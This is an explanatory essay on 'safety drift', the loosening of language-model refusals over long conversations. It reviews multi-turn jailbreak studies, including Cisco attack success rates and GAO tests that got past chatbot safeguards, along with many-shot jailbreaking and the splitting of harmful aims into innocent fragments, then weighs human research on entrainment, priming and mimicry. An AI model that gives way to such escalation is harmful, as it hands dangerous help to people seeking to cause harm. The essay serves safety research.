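# Conversational entrainment and the loosening of refusals in long conversations with language models

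## The question and the rival explanations

A chatbot may refuse a request at the start of a conversation and grant it to the same person twenty messages later, when nothing but the conversation has changed. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and their makers train them further to turn down dangerous requests. That training tends to work best when the request opens the conversation. Safety drift is a model's growing tendency, over one conversation, to do what it would have refused at the start.

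One possible explanation for the loosening of refusals in long conversations is what psychologists call entrainment, in which two speakers who talk for a while settle on the same words and the same ways of describing things. Speakers are also more likely to use a word, sentence form or idea just after encountering it, which is called priming. Language models echo their users too, so a model whose replies have adopted a user's description of a project may become less likely to refuse the next step in it. This explanation is plausible, but it has at least four rivals, some of them much more mundane.

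### Recent tests

Attackers can still get recent models to produce forbidden output in conversation. For *Proprietary Problems*, a May 2026 Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models. They gave each model 2,006 single prompts designed to draw out forbidden output. In a second test, an attacker held conversations with the models and adapted to their replies, for a total of 6,986 attacks. The figures below are attack success rates, the share of attempts in which a judge finds that the model produced the forbidden output.

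| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-prompt rate of the 15, and it still gave way in about one attack in nine once the attacker could keep talking. All three Amazon models went the other way and did much better in conversation than on single prompts. The comparison is not a clean one, though. The single prompts and the conversations were different material, the Cisco team deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and Conley and Chang themselves call the design comparative rather than causal. (In July, Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is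 fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relayed a Wall Street Journal account of Cisco researchers getting past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The 88% in that headline matches the top rate in the May report.)

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, the testers' prompts triggered safeguards (denials, removed content, suspended accounts) on every platform. The testers then used common techniques to get round the safeguards and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, in under 12 hours each time. GAO ran only one test per platform, so the only success rate it can report is four out of four. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's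 account of the tests, adds that prewritten prompts failed on all four platforms and that improvised follow-ups then worked.

Newer models vary a lot in how well they resist attacks. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, found that two of four leading models withstood every attack it ran, while the other two were easy to break.

### How a chat model reads a conversation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of a few hundred words takes a few hundred such steps.

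Chat is a layer on top of this. The software keeps a transcript that holds any instructions from the operator (the system prompt), every user message and every reply, with markers to show whose turn it is. When the user sends a tenth message, the network computes its reply from the whole transcript and not from the tenth message alone. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 45 methods for attacking models through conversation, write the arrangement in two lines:

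r_t ~ V( · | q_t, H_{t−1})

H_t = H_{t−1} ∪ {(q_t, r_t)}

Here q_t is the user's message at turn t, r_t is the reply, V is the model and H is the history. The model draws its reply from a probability distribution that depends on the new message and on everything before it, and then the message and the reply both join the history. (Real systems store intermediate results to save work, but the outcome is the same as if the model reread everything.)

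A model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay fixed during a conversation, so the model at turn ten is the same as at turn one. If it behaves differently, the cause is the transcript, the random sampling of its output, or a filter outside the model.

The model also has no private memory of having written its earlier replies. A researcher with the right access can insert assistant replies that the model never produced into the transcript, and the network will process them exactly as it processes its own. Researchers can therefore keep the user's side of a conversation and replace everything the other speaker said, an experiment that nobody can run on people.

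### Refusals, and how testers count them

Safety training adjusts a model's weights so that refusals become likely after dangerous requests. Li and colleagues list the usual safety methods as training on preferences between replies, training on data from staged attacks, and defences that operate while the model is in use. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is still a sequence of tokens, and its probability depends on the transcript so far. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) goes further and argues that safety training sets no fixed boundary, since models that withstand isolated prompts can fail once a history has built up.

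A multi-turn jailbreak is an attempt to get a refused output through a series of messages instead of one. Li and colleagues count it as a success if the judge's score reaches a set threshold at any turn up to the limit N. A rate on that definition can only go up as N grows, which matters a good deal for the question here. Write p_t for the chance that the model grants the request at turn t, having refused it until then. The success rate over N turns is

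1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_N).

Safety drift is the claim that p_t rises with t. But the multi-turn success rate rises with N even if p_t stays constant. A high multi-turn rate is therefore compatible with no drift, and most headline numbers in this field are multi-turn rates.

Published success rates also depend on how each study measures them. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran five well-known attack methods on 159 harmful requests, with the number of turns, retries and sampled strategies held equal. Some methods lost much of their advantage, and the ranking changed. It changed again when different judges scored the attacks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, cites such differences as the reason not to compare published success rates at all. Comparisons within one study, which varied one factor and held the rest constant, are far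 more reliable than comparisons across studies.

### Five explanations

One possible explanation is **entrainment or priming**. Over many turns, the model's replies pick up the user's vocabulary and framing. Each reply then becomes part of the transcript and makes the same vocabulary more likely in later replies. A refusal often has to describe the request differently, for example as an attack when both parties have been calling it an exercise. If the transcript makes the shared description very likely and the new one unlikely, refusals should become rarer. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar when they write that the model may have accepted parts of the framing by the time the real request arrives.

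**In-context learning from earlier compliance.** A model learns in context when it picks up a task or behaviour from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. A model given five English words with their French translations, for example, will translate a sixth. Similarly, a transcript in which the assistant has said yes thirty times gives the model examples of saying yes. Many-shot jailbreaking deliberately fills the input with examples of an assistant complying. On this account, refusals loosen because the model continues the pattern of requests followed by help, and the particular words hardly matter.

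**Dilution by length.** Safety instructions may lose influence as a conversation grows because they make up a smaller share of the text, which might fall from half at turn one to a hundredth at turn fifty. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled the inputs of Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens and found that length mattered more than content. Harmless questions and answers raised attack success rates about as much as harmful ones, and so did meaningless text in the Llama models. Most of these runs also included an instruction that pushed the model towards misbehaviour, so length was not the only influence. The effect is also inconsistent. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of models acting as agents on long inputs, reports that refusal rates shifted unpredictably as the padding grew, and rose in some models.

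**Thinly spread intent.** Under this explanation, the user has divided a harmful aim into innocent pieces, and the last request looks harmless because by itself it is. The model's readiness to help has not changed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on harmful requests broken into fragments and scattered through a long text, with a neutral question at the end. The models generally refused the same requests when stated outright, but refused less often when they had to infer the aim, particularly in longer texts. They could often infer it, but did not reliably refuse when they did. More reasoning effort helped somewhat, which may be part of why Grok did so much better in Cisco's tests with reasoning switched on, though its single-prompt rate fell too.

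The GAO tests offer a hint of the same thing. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the exercise and judged that three fell short of its policy. Although OpenAI faulted fewer than 1% of the replies, the conversation as a whole still gave GAO what it was looking for.

**More attempts** could raise the success rate even without drift, because replies involve chance and a request that fails once may succeed on the next try. GPT-5.4 complied with 2.74% of Cisco's single prompts. Ten independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 24% of the time (1 − 0.9726¹⁰ ≈ 0.24), and Conley and Chang measured a rate of 24.68% in conversation. By the same calculation, matching the conversational rate would take between five and six tries for Claude Opus 4.5 and between six and seven for Gemini 3 Pro. This doesn't establish what happened in those conversations, because real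 tries are not independent, some requests are much harder than others, and the single-prompt and conversational rates come from different prompts. It does show that one needs to assume little drift to get rates of that size.

There is better evidence that the number of attempts matters. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 attack scenarios, tests an attacking model against a defending model that keeps no memory between rounds, so the defender cannot drift. The attacker's success rate was 0–1% in the first round and 8.3–19.0% when it had fifteen rounds. The attacker learned from each failure, so this was more than blind repetition, but only the attacker changed between rounds.

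### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are inferred from the explanations as just stated and are not experimental results. "Invented history" means earlier replies that a researcher wrote into the transcript and the model never produced.

| Explanation | Larger models | Order of turns | Who said the earlier words | Does an invented history work as well? | Do earlier refusals strengthen later ones? |
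|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrainment or priming | No clear prediction; repeating words takes little ability | Recent wording counts most | Either speaker for priming; for settled wording, both must have used it | Yes, if the wording is the same | Yes, refusing language makes more of it likely |
| In-context learning | More drift, because they learn better from examples | Number of examples counts most; recent ones may weigh more | The assistant: its compliance is the example | Yes | Yes, they are examples of refusing |
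| Dilution by length | Less drift, if they handle long text better | None, apart from distance from the instructions | Irrelevant | Yes, and so does unrelated filler | No, they are only more text |
| Thinly spread intent | Less drift, if they piece the aim together and act on it | Matters: the telling piece must come late or stay apart from the rest | Mostly the user, who holds the aim | Yes, if it hides the aim equally well | Yes, if the refusal names the aim |
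| More attempts | Only through the chance per try | None | Irrelevant | No, an invented turn is not a try | No, each try has the same chance |

The table's model size column is a poor test in practice, because larger models usually also differ from smaller ones in their safety training. Kim and colleagues found larger Llama models more vulnerable even to meaningless filler. No row of the table fully predicts this result, since in-context learning correctly predicts only the effect of size and dilution only the effect of filler.

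Earlier refusals provide stronger evidence. If a model that has refused once becomes more likely to refuse again, length and repetition can't fully explain the model's behavior, because under both explanations a refusal has the same effect as any other turn. Repetition is also the easiest explanation to rule out. Researchers can make the same request the same number of times, but in a fresh conversation each time. If the model still complies more often in the continuous conversation, the difference is not due to the number of tries.

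Entrainment and in-context learning are much harder to distinguish. Both explanations hold that earlier turns make similar later turns more likely, and they differ only in whether the similarity that matters is in wording or in compliance. An experimenter could rewrite a history of compliance in different vocabulary while keeping every act of compliance. If refusals still loosen, the shared wording contributed little. Another useful test would be a history in which the two sides share much of their wording but the assistant has not yet agreed to anything doubtful. Without some such control, finding that conversations with loosening refusals also converge in wording is very weak evidence for entrainment, because long, cooperative conversations tend to do both.

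All five explanations can be true at once. As an ordinary escalating conversation goes on, it gets longer, gives the user more tries, accumulates compliance and shared terms, and often ends with a request less explicit than the user would have made at the start. Li and colleagues group the explanations into two hypotheses. The accumulation hypothesis attributes the loosening of refusals to the amount of context, and the organisation hypothesis attributes it to how the context is arranged. Experiments that change the order of the turns while keeping their number fixed can test one against the other. The causes can also reinforce each other. A user who asks ten times may get a partial answer once by luck, and from then on the transcript contains an example of the assistant complying, in words that both sides have used.

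## Experiments on how people converge in wording

The entrainment explanation relies on an analogy with people, and the research on people goes back about forty years. It covers entrainment and priming, which are different things. Both produce convergence, which here means a measured similarity between two speakers' language, whatever the cause. The causes probably differ, and that affects what to expect from a chatbot.

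### Settling on a description

Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, had pairs of Glasgow students play a computer game from separate rooms. Each player moved a marker through a maze of boxes joined by paths, some blocked by gates. To change their own gates, a player had to guide their partner onto a special box. Only the player giving the guidance could see which boxes were special, so the two had to keep telling each other where they were. Over 56 games, 29 pairs produced 1,396 descriptions of locations.

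Players had four basic ways to describe a location: give a route from a landmark ("go two along and two up"), use coordinates ("C 4"), name a line of boxes and a place on it, or pick out a shape in the maze and specify part of it. Garrod and Anderson could compare two games for 20 of the pairs. In the first game, both players favoured the same kind of description in 10 pairs. In the second, they did so in 19 pairs, when chance would have produced a match just under 30% of the time.

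The pairs seldom converged by discussing how to describe things. Garrod and Anderson found explicit negotiation in only 15 games, usually after something had gone wrong, and just 59% of the later descriptions in those games fitted the agreed scheme. They proposed a much simpler rule, which they called output/input co-ordination, in which speakers describe things in the same way they had to interpret their partner's last description. A speaker who follows this rule doesn't need to think about what the partner knows.

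Garrod and Anderson pointed out that if both players follow the rule strictly, neither can ever introduce anything new. Yet players did change, with only 4 of 36 mainly using coordinates in the first game and 11 in the second. Garrod and Anderson's explanation was that one player sometimes leads while the other follows. In one pair, player B changed the scheme whenever he liked and queried A's descriptions when they didn't fit, while A never queried B's.

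They also noticed that two people can use the same words with different ideas behind them. The centre of a five-by-five grid is "C 3" whichever corner one counts from. Two players could both say "C 3", think they understood each other, and discover several moves later that they had been labelling the grid differently.

A year earlier, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had shown how much work people put into agreeing on a name. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat on either side of a screen, each student with the same 12 figures cut from black paper. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the figures in a set order. They did this six times, with a new order each time. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. One director first described a figure as one that "looks like a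 person who's ice skating", but with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round, the director called it just "the ice skater".

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explained this as a process of offer and acceptance. The speaker offers a description, and the pair doesn't go on until the listener accepts it, either by saying so or by letting the conversation continue. If the listener doesn't, one of them repairs, expands or replaces it. The matcher accepted the director's first attempt outright for 18% of the figures in the first round and for 84% in the last.

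Directors' descriptions got shorter within each round, by 4.6 words per position in the first round but by only 0.4 in the last. The number of remaining figures shrank at the same rate in both rounds, so having fewer figures left on the table probably doesn't fully explain why directors used fewer words. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a director who is already down to eight words has little left to cut. Better evidence comes from an earlier study by Krauss and Weinheimer, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite, where speakers shortened their descriptions with repetition only if their listeners could talk back.

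In 1996 Brennan and Clark named these arrangements "conceptual pacts", meaning temporary agreements between two particular speakers to see and name a thing in one way. In their experiments, pairs matched picture cards, and some sets held several shoes, so a director had to say something like "the pennyloafer". When a later set held only one shoe, many directors kept saying "pennyloafer" although "shoe" would have been enough. Directors who had been given a new partner were more likely to go back to "shoe". People in different conversations had only about a 10% chance of using the same term for a common object. Later experiments have not always found that speakers keep these names when they no longer need them, so pacts may be less binding than the shoe example suggests.

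### Repeating a sentence form

In Bock's 1986 experiments on grammar, people alternately repeated sentences aloud and described unrelated pictures, without having a conversation. Someone who had just repeated a passive sentence was more likely to describe the next picture in the passive. Psychologists call this structural or syntactic priming, and people are generally unaware they are doing it. In later experiments of this kind in English, people used a sentence form about 12% more on average when they had just encountered it.

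For a while, researchers did not know whether one speaker could prime another. On one influential view, priming came from the mental procedures for building a sentence, which differ from those for understanding one. If so, hearing a sentence form would not lead anyone to use it.

Branigan, Pickering and Cleland (2000), in *Syntactic co-ordination in dialogue*, tested this by having 24 people each play a game with a partner who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for the experimenters and reading from a script. The two sat on either side of a divider and took turns describing a picture for the other to find. Many of the pictures could be described in two ways, such as "the girl giving the book to the boy" and "the girl giving the boy the book". The script varied which form the partner used just before the volunteer's turn, and half the volunteers always described a picture with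 the same verb the partner had just used.

| Form the partner had just used | Volunteers using the "to" form, same verb | Volunteers using the "to" form, different verb |
|---|---|---|
| "giving the book to the boy" | 86% | 65% |
| "giving the boy the book" | 31% | 39% |

The partner's choice of grammar shifted the volunteers' choice by 55 percentage points when both used the same verb and by 26 points when the verbs differed. The pictures showed different people and objects, so when the verbs also differed, the volunteers had little to copy except the grammar.

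One experiment with 24 volunteers might be a fluke, but this one fits a large body of evidence. Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, pooled 73 articles with more than 5,000 participants. They measured the effect as a log odds ratio:

log odds ratio = log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) )

Here p₁ is the probability that a person uses a form after meeting it, and p₀ is the probability without the prime. The pooled odds ratio was 1.67 when the two sentences shared no key word and 3.26 when they did, usually because the verb was repeated. A form that people would otherwise use half the time therefore rises to 63% or 77%. A form that they use 10% of the time would rise to about 16% or 27%, so they would still usually choose another form.

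Mahowald and colleagues also checked how reliable these experiments are. In a subset of studies that tested whether priming happens, they found no sign of serious selective reporting, and the average study had an 82% chance of detecting a true effect. Studies of what makes priming stronger or weaker had only a 53% chance, which is unfortunate because those studies could settle why people converge.

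### Why people converge

Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, proposed that most convergence is automatic priming, an account known as the interactive alignment model. In their account, hearing a word or sentence form leaves it more active in the listener's mind. Speaking draws on the same store as listening, as Branigan and colleagues' result suggests, so the listener can then produce that word or form more easily. The other person then hears it again, and the loop continues. Similarity at one level also spreads to the next. People who share a verb are more likely to share a sentence form, and people who use words in the same way tend to form the same picture of what they are talking about. People can also reason about what a partner knows, but in this model they do so mainly when the automatic process fails, because it takes effort.

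Pickering and Garrod described the priming in Branigan and colleagues' dialogue as exactly comparable to priming in people who produce sentences alone. The effect is of the same kind, but it looks larger in dialogue. When the verbs differed, the shift was 26 points, about twice the average for people speaking alone, and it was larger still when the verb was repeated. Having a partner may add to the priming.

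Brennan and Clark give the partner a much bigger role in their explanation. Two speakers converge on "the ice skater" because one proposed it and the other accepted it. Each can then expect the other to understand it and has a reason to keep using it. The agreement holds only for that pair, so neither should expect a stranger to know it, and it is odd for a familiar partner to suddenly use a different term.

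Chang, Dell and Bock (2006) treated priming as a by-product of learning. Their computer model learned grammar by predicting the next word of a sentence and adjusting itself after errors. When they left learning on while the model processed a priming sentence, the small adjustment that followed was enough to make it favour the same form afterwards. If people work this way, an unexpected sentence form should produce a larger error, and so a larger adjustment, than a common one. The adjustments should also last and add up over many sentences.

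Giles's accommodation theory, from the 1970s, explains changes in speech by social motives. People shift towards a partner's way of speaking when they want approval or an easier conversation, and shift away to mark a difference. In an experiment by Bourhis and Giles, a man with an upper-class English accent called Welsh a dying language, and people learning Welsh responded by broadening their Welsh accents, whereas priming alone would have pushed them towards his accent.

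### Evidence that separates the explanations

Priming lasts longer than the simplest automatic account allows. On that account, a sentence form stays active only for a moment, so other sentences should soon displace it. Bock and Griffin (2000), in *The Persistence of Structural Priming*, tested short-term activation against longer-term learning and found that priming survived ten intervening sentences. People with amnesia also show priming from sentences they can't remember. Both results favour learning. Mahowald and colleagues found that the extra effect of a repeated verb fades quickly, while the effect of the grammar alone fades slowly. Priming most likely involves both slow learning of sentence forms and a brief memory for particular words.

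*When conceptual pacts are broken* (Metzing and Brennan, 2003) tested whether people form pacts with a particular partner or merely come to associate an object with a word. A listener first settled on a name for an object with one partner. Later, either that partner or a newcomer called the object something else. Listeners had more difficulty with the new name when it came from the original partner. If they had only learned an association, the speaker should not have mattered, so they had apparently kept track of who had agreed to what. Researchers still disagree about how general this effect is and how early in comprehension it happens.

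People's beliefs about a partner also affect how much they copy the partner's words, even when the partner behaves identically. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments in which people name a picture that has two acceptable names, such as "bus" and "coach", after their partner has used one of them. Branigan and colleagues (2011) found that people copied the partner's word more when they believed the partner was a computer than when they believed it was a person. They also copied a computer more when it was presented as basic than when it was presented as advanced, although both systems gave the same responses. Cai and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect using recordings presented as a native adult, a native child or a foreign adult. Speakers reused the child's and the foreigner's words more than the native adult's.

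Priming alone can't explain these differences, since the participants met the same words in each condition. Wu and Cai propose that speakers make an extra effort for a partner who might otherwise fail to understand them. Reusing the partner's own word is an easy way to do this, because it is the one word the partner certainly knows. In at least one exception, speakers who were language learners themselves copied native partners more than non-native ones in typed conversation, perhaps because they took the native speaker as a model.

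Few people now think of current chatbots as basic systems, and Wu and Cai report that the effect found earlier with computers does not seem to extend to them. In a 2026 study by Blevins, users typing to one company's language models converged towards them about as much as people do towards each other in text conversations. Li found in 2025 that people in spoken dialogue repeated their partner's sentence structures less if they believed the partner was artificial, although the partner was the same person throughout. If people copy a machine because they think it is limited, the effect should weaken as machines improve, and it looks as if it has. Social motives might also explain Li's result, since people have less reason to seek a machine's approval.

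All of this concerns people copying machines, and safety drift would require the reverse. The most relevant experiment in Wu and Cai's review is probably one by Zhang and Cai from 2026, because speakers picked up a way of looking at people rather than just reusing a word. A partner consistently described people in pictures by their appearance, calling a doctor "the white coat". Speakers then did the same with people the partner had never mentioned, describing a lawyer, for example, as someone wearing a tie. They did this more when the partner was a child or a foreigner, and the adjustment was larger when the partner could hear them and had to find the picture than when a staged fault had cut the partner off.

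None of the four explanations covers everything. Priming and learning explain convergence in grammar well, but they do less well on names, where it matters who the partner is and what the speaker thinks the partner can understand. Accommodation explains why people sometimes diverge in wording, which the other three mostly do not address. The explanations are also compatible, since a person can repeat a sentence form automatically and choose a name deliberately in the same sentence.

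### Does it happen in ordinary conversation?

In most of these experiments, people said little besides descriptions. Branigan and colleagues allowed their volunteers only one other remark, a request to repeat. In *Putting the interaction back into dialogue*, a comment on Pickering and Garrod's article, Schegloff objected that their idea of dialogue left out actual interaction. He had spent nearly forty years studying recorded conversations, in which people mostly do things like answer, object, invite and complain.

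In 2014, Healey, Purver and Howes measured how much grammatical structure people's turns shared with what the other person had said, using two large collections of everyday conversations. Some similarity is expected anyway because all English speakers use many of the same constructions, so they compared the real conversations with artificial ones that matched a speaker's turns with turns from somebody in a different conversation. Once they had allowed for repeated words, they found that people repeated each other's constructions *less* than expected by chance. Their explanation was that a useful reply usually has to do something new. For example, if someone asks where the keys are, replying with another question of the same form doesn't help much.

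This seriously challenges the idea that conversation is full of automatic grammatical copying, but it is less of a challenge to priming itself. Priming experiments study cases where a speaker has two ways of saying nearly the same thing, and Mahowald and colleagues deliberately restricted their analysis to such pairs and left out free conversation. Most turns in ordinary talk offer no such choice, so a general measure of grammatical similarity will mostly reflect differences in what people are trying to do. Healey, Purver and Howes themselves concluded that the demands of conversation overwhelm priming, which is compatible with priming still occurring.

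The kind of conversation probably matters as well. Reitter, Moore and Keller found in 2006 that speakers were more open to priming from their partner in task-oriented dialogues than in spontaneous conversation. Many chatbot conversations are closer to task-oriented dialogues, because the user wants code fixed or a letter written. In their 2014 study, Healey, Purver and Howes looked for repeated grammar over and above repeated words, so their result is little evidence about shared names and descriptions. Their finding is compatible with explaining the loosening of refusals by shared vocabulary, but harder to reconcile with an explanation based on general grammatical alignment.

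### What a language model would have to show

A model that repeats its user's words gives only weak evidence of entrainment, because two people who discuss the same broken printer will both say "cartridge" whether or not either has influenced the other. Stronger evidence requires at least the comparison that Healey, Purver and Howes made, which here means checking whether the model's replies are closer to this user's wording than to that of another user with the same problem.

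If the mechanism is the same kind of priming seen in people, it should also work without shared words. After a user writes "gave the boy the book", the model should be more likely to write "sent the client the invoice" than "sent the invoice to the client", and the effect should be stronger if the verb is the same. In people, the boost from repeating the verb is short-lived, while the effect of the grammar lasts. A system that only copied words from its input would not be expected to show this pattern, but whether language models show it has to be measured.

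A pact is a stricter test because it depends on acceptance. Suppose a user calls a plan "the exercise" ten times. This could prime the model whether it takes up the term or keeps saying "the attack", but the two parties have agreed on a name only if it takes up the term. A pact should also depend on the partner. If a message announces that a different person has taken over the keyboard, a human speaker would rely less on the old names, even though the earlier transcript is unchanged. A model that carried on as before would be showing something closer to an association than to a pact.

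People copy a partner's wording more when they think the partner may not understand them. A similar test would give a model identical messages from a user who presents as a child, a language learner or a native-speaking adult. If the model reused the user's terms equally in each case, it would lack the adjustment that Wu and Cai describe, though it might still converge for other reasons.

Implicit learning cannot carry over literally to chatbots, because their weights stay fixed during a conversation. Chang, Dell and Bock's model and today's language models both learned by predicting the next word, but for a chatbot that learning happened before the conversation began. A chatbot might still behave as if it were learning, with rarer forms having a larger effect and repeated exposure adding up. The cause would then have to be how the network uses the transcript, which is the in-context learning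 explanation.

The entrainment explanation requires a shared description to change both what the model calls things and what it will agree to do. The largest gap in these experiments is on the second point. Zhang and Cai's speakers went some way towards it when they applied a partner's viewpoint to new pictures, but they had no reason to object to describing a lawyer by his tie. The maze players and their partners all wanted to get through the maze, and the directors and their partners all wanted the figures in order. Since nobody had a reason to refuse, the experiments leave open whether people who converge in wording also give in to requests they would otherwise resist.

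## Studies of whether people who converge also give way

Even among people, shared wording may not lead to giving way. Psychologists have looked for this link in police interviews, hostage negotiations and restaurants, with mixed results.

### How a word can carry a concession

In a hypothetical police interview, a bookkeeper says she meant to repay the £2,000 she moved from her employer's account to her own. She calls the transfer "the loan", and the detective calls it "the theft". "Theft" implies that she had no permission and didn't intend to return the money, which is what they disagree about. If the detective asks what time the theft took place and she answers "about four", she hasn't confessed, but she has let the word pass. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account of conversation, letting the talk continue counts as accepting a description. If she wants to object three questions later,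 she has to reopen something that seemed settled.

*Language Style Matching and Police Interrogation Outcomes* (Richardson, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) describes accepting another speaker's use of language as a step towards accepting their view of the situation. It cites a study of drivers who came back to find that traffic wardens had immobilised their cars. The drivers raised their voices but the wardens didn't, which the researchers interpreted as a refusal to empathise.

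But people often use a word without agreeing with what it implies. Opponents of the USA PATRIOT Act call it the Patriot Act without thinking it patriotic, and the students who matched paper figures said "the ice skater" without believing that anyone was skating. A shared name helps people be sure they are discussing the same thing. It can weaken someone's resistance only if they also draw the conclusions the name suggests.

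### Interrogations and hostage negotiations

Richardson and colleagues studied transcripts of 64 interrogations by a Canadian police organisation. The alleged offences ranged from cheque fraud to homicide, and 25 of the suspects confessed. The measure was language style matching, which compares how often two speakers use nine kinds of function word, such as articles, pronouns, prepositions and negations. For articles, the score is

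LSM = 1 − |a_I − a_S| / (a_I + a_S + 0.0001)

where a_I and a_S are the percentages of the interrogator's and the suspect's words that are articles. If articles make up 6% of one speaker's words and 4% of the other's, the score is 0.80. The overall score is the average over the nine kinds.

Richardson and colleagues expected more matching in the interrogations that led to confessions, but the averages were almost identical, at 0.85 with a confession and 0.86 without. However, when they compared each turn with the one just before it, suspects who confessed matched their interrogators more than their interrogators matched them. In the other interrogations, neither side did clearly more of the matching. This difference was fairly large for psychology (d = 0.67, p = 0.036). The suspects who confessed also matched more as the interrogation went on. The confession can't have caused this increase,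 because the researchers cut everything after it.

The order of events still doesn't show that matching caused the confessions. A suspect who has seen strong evidence may decide to confess, become more cooperative and start to sound like the interrogator, then wait for a chance to make the confession. Richardson and colleagues raise this possibility and can't rule it out. The trend over time is also weaker evidence because it covers the first 193 turns, the average length of an interrogation. Shorter interrogations end before that, so the later points come from a different mix of suspects than the earlier ones.

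The bigger problem for the entrainment explanation is that the measure leaves out nouns. The bookkeeper and the detective could get a perfect score while she says "the loan" and he says "the theft". Pronouns, auxiliary verbs, prepositions and quantifiers accounted for most of the difference between the two groups, which is weak evidence for Richardson and colleagues' suggestion that suspects were adopting the interrogator's view of the world.

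Taylor and Thomas (2008), in *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome*, used a similar method on nine hostage negotiations in the United States, four of which ended peacefully through talking. Over whole stretches of conversation, the police negotiator's and hostage taker's use of 18 kinds of word correlated at 0.46 on average in the successful cases and 0.05 in the others. From one turn to the next, the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.05 and 0.04. If each turn were priming the next, a difference should have shown up there too.

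As in the interrogations, the side that gave way seems to have done more of the matching. The police led the style in more word categories when the negotiation succeeded, and the hostage takers led in more when it failed. However, the comparison of 0.46 with 0.05 uses word categories as data points, and there were only nine negotiations, so one or two unusual cases could have produced much of the gap. Matching also stayed fairly steady during the successful negotiations, while it swung up and down in the failed ones. If convergence gradually wore down resistance, matching should have built up before the hostage takers gave way. In the failed negotiations, the two sides also matched each other's negations, so people can converge on saying no.

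Some evidence suggests that agreement comes before matching. In one experiment that Richardson and colleagues cite, students discussing holiday destinations mimicked a partner more when the partner shared their opinion. A study of the White House tapes from the Watergate affair found that President Nixon's aides generally matched his style of speech. John Dean apparently lost his loyalty to Nixon first and then stopped matching him. By their last conversation he had stopped, and he believed that he was going to take the blame.

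Matching accompanies success only in some settings. *The Cooperation Link* (Richardson, McCulloch and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments that varied whether pairs had equal power and whether they cooperated or competed. When partners cooperated as equals, pairs who matched more did better. In competitive negotiations, matching went with better outcomes only if one partner had more power. The researchers assigned the power and the task but did not control how much people matched, so the link between matching and success is a correlation. They also cite Ireland and Henderson, who found that negotiators who matched more took longer and were less likely to reach a deal.

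### Experiments that assign the copying

Experiments can test whether copying changes what people agree to by telling someone to copy. Van Baaren and colleagues (2003), in *Mimicry for money*, had a waitress repeat some customers' orders word for word. These customers left larger tips than the ones she didn't mimic, and a second experiment found that mimicked customers also tipped more than her customers had before the study began. Kulesza, Dolinski and colleagues (2014), in *The Echo Effect*, tested this at a currency exchange office. Customers were more willing to help after hearing their own words repeated, whatever the order of the repeated words. Swaab and colleagues (2011) told people negotiating online to mimic their partner's wording. Those who did so early in the negotiation got more for themselves because their partner trusted them more.

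These experiments are good evidence of cause and effect, but the person who copied was not the one who gave way. The waitress copied the customer, who then tipped. The entrainment explanation of safety drift has the chatbot doing both, copying the user and then loosening its refusals. Taken literally, the tipping result implies that a user should echo the chatbot to get it to give way. In the interrogations, the suspects both copied and gave way, but nobody assigned the copying, so none of these studies is an experiment on whether copying makes the copier give way.

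Mimicry may also have less effect than the early experiments suggested. In *The spillover effect of mimicry*, Muniak, Genschow and colleagues ran two field experiments, with 460 people in total, to test whether being mimicked by one person makes people more generous to someone else. Mimicry made people more likely to donate but didn't increase the amount they gave, and the effect was weaker than earlier work had assumed. In *Mimicry or Responsiveness?*, Kulesza, Muniak and colleagues (2023) point out that in most of these experiments, the person who doesn't mimic also withholds any natural reaction. Customers might tip less because a silent waitress seems rude, in which case ordinary acknowledgement would work as well as repetition.

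In another experiment, *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness* (2023), a researcher's assistant either mimicked each of 180 women or deliberately did the opposite of what she did. The women's empathy, not the mimicry, predicted how close they felt to the assistant and how much they helped. An earlier review, *Cognitive mechanisms for responding to mimicry from others* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016), described the effects of mimicry, such as liking, as fragile because they change with the situation and the person.

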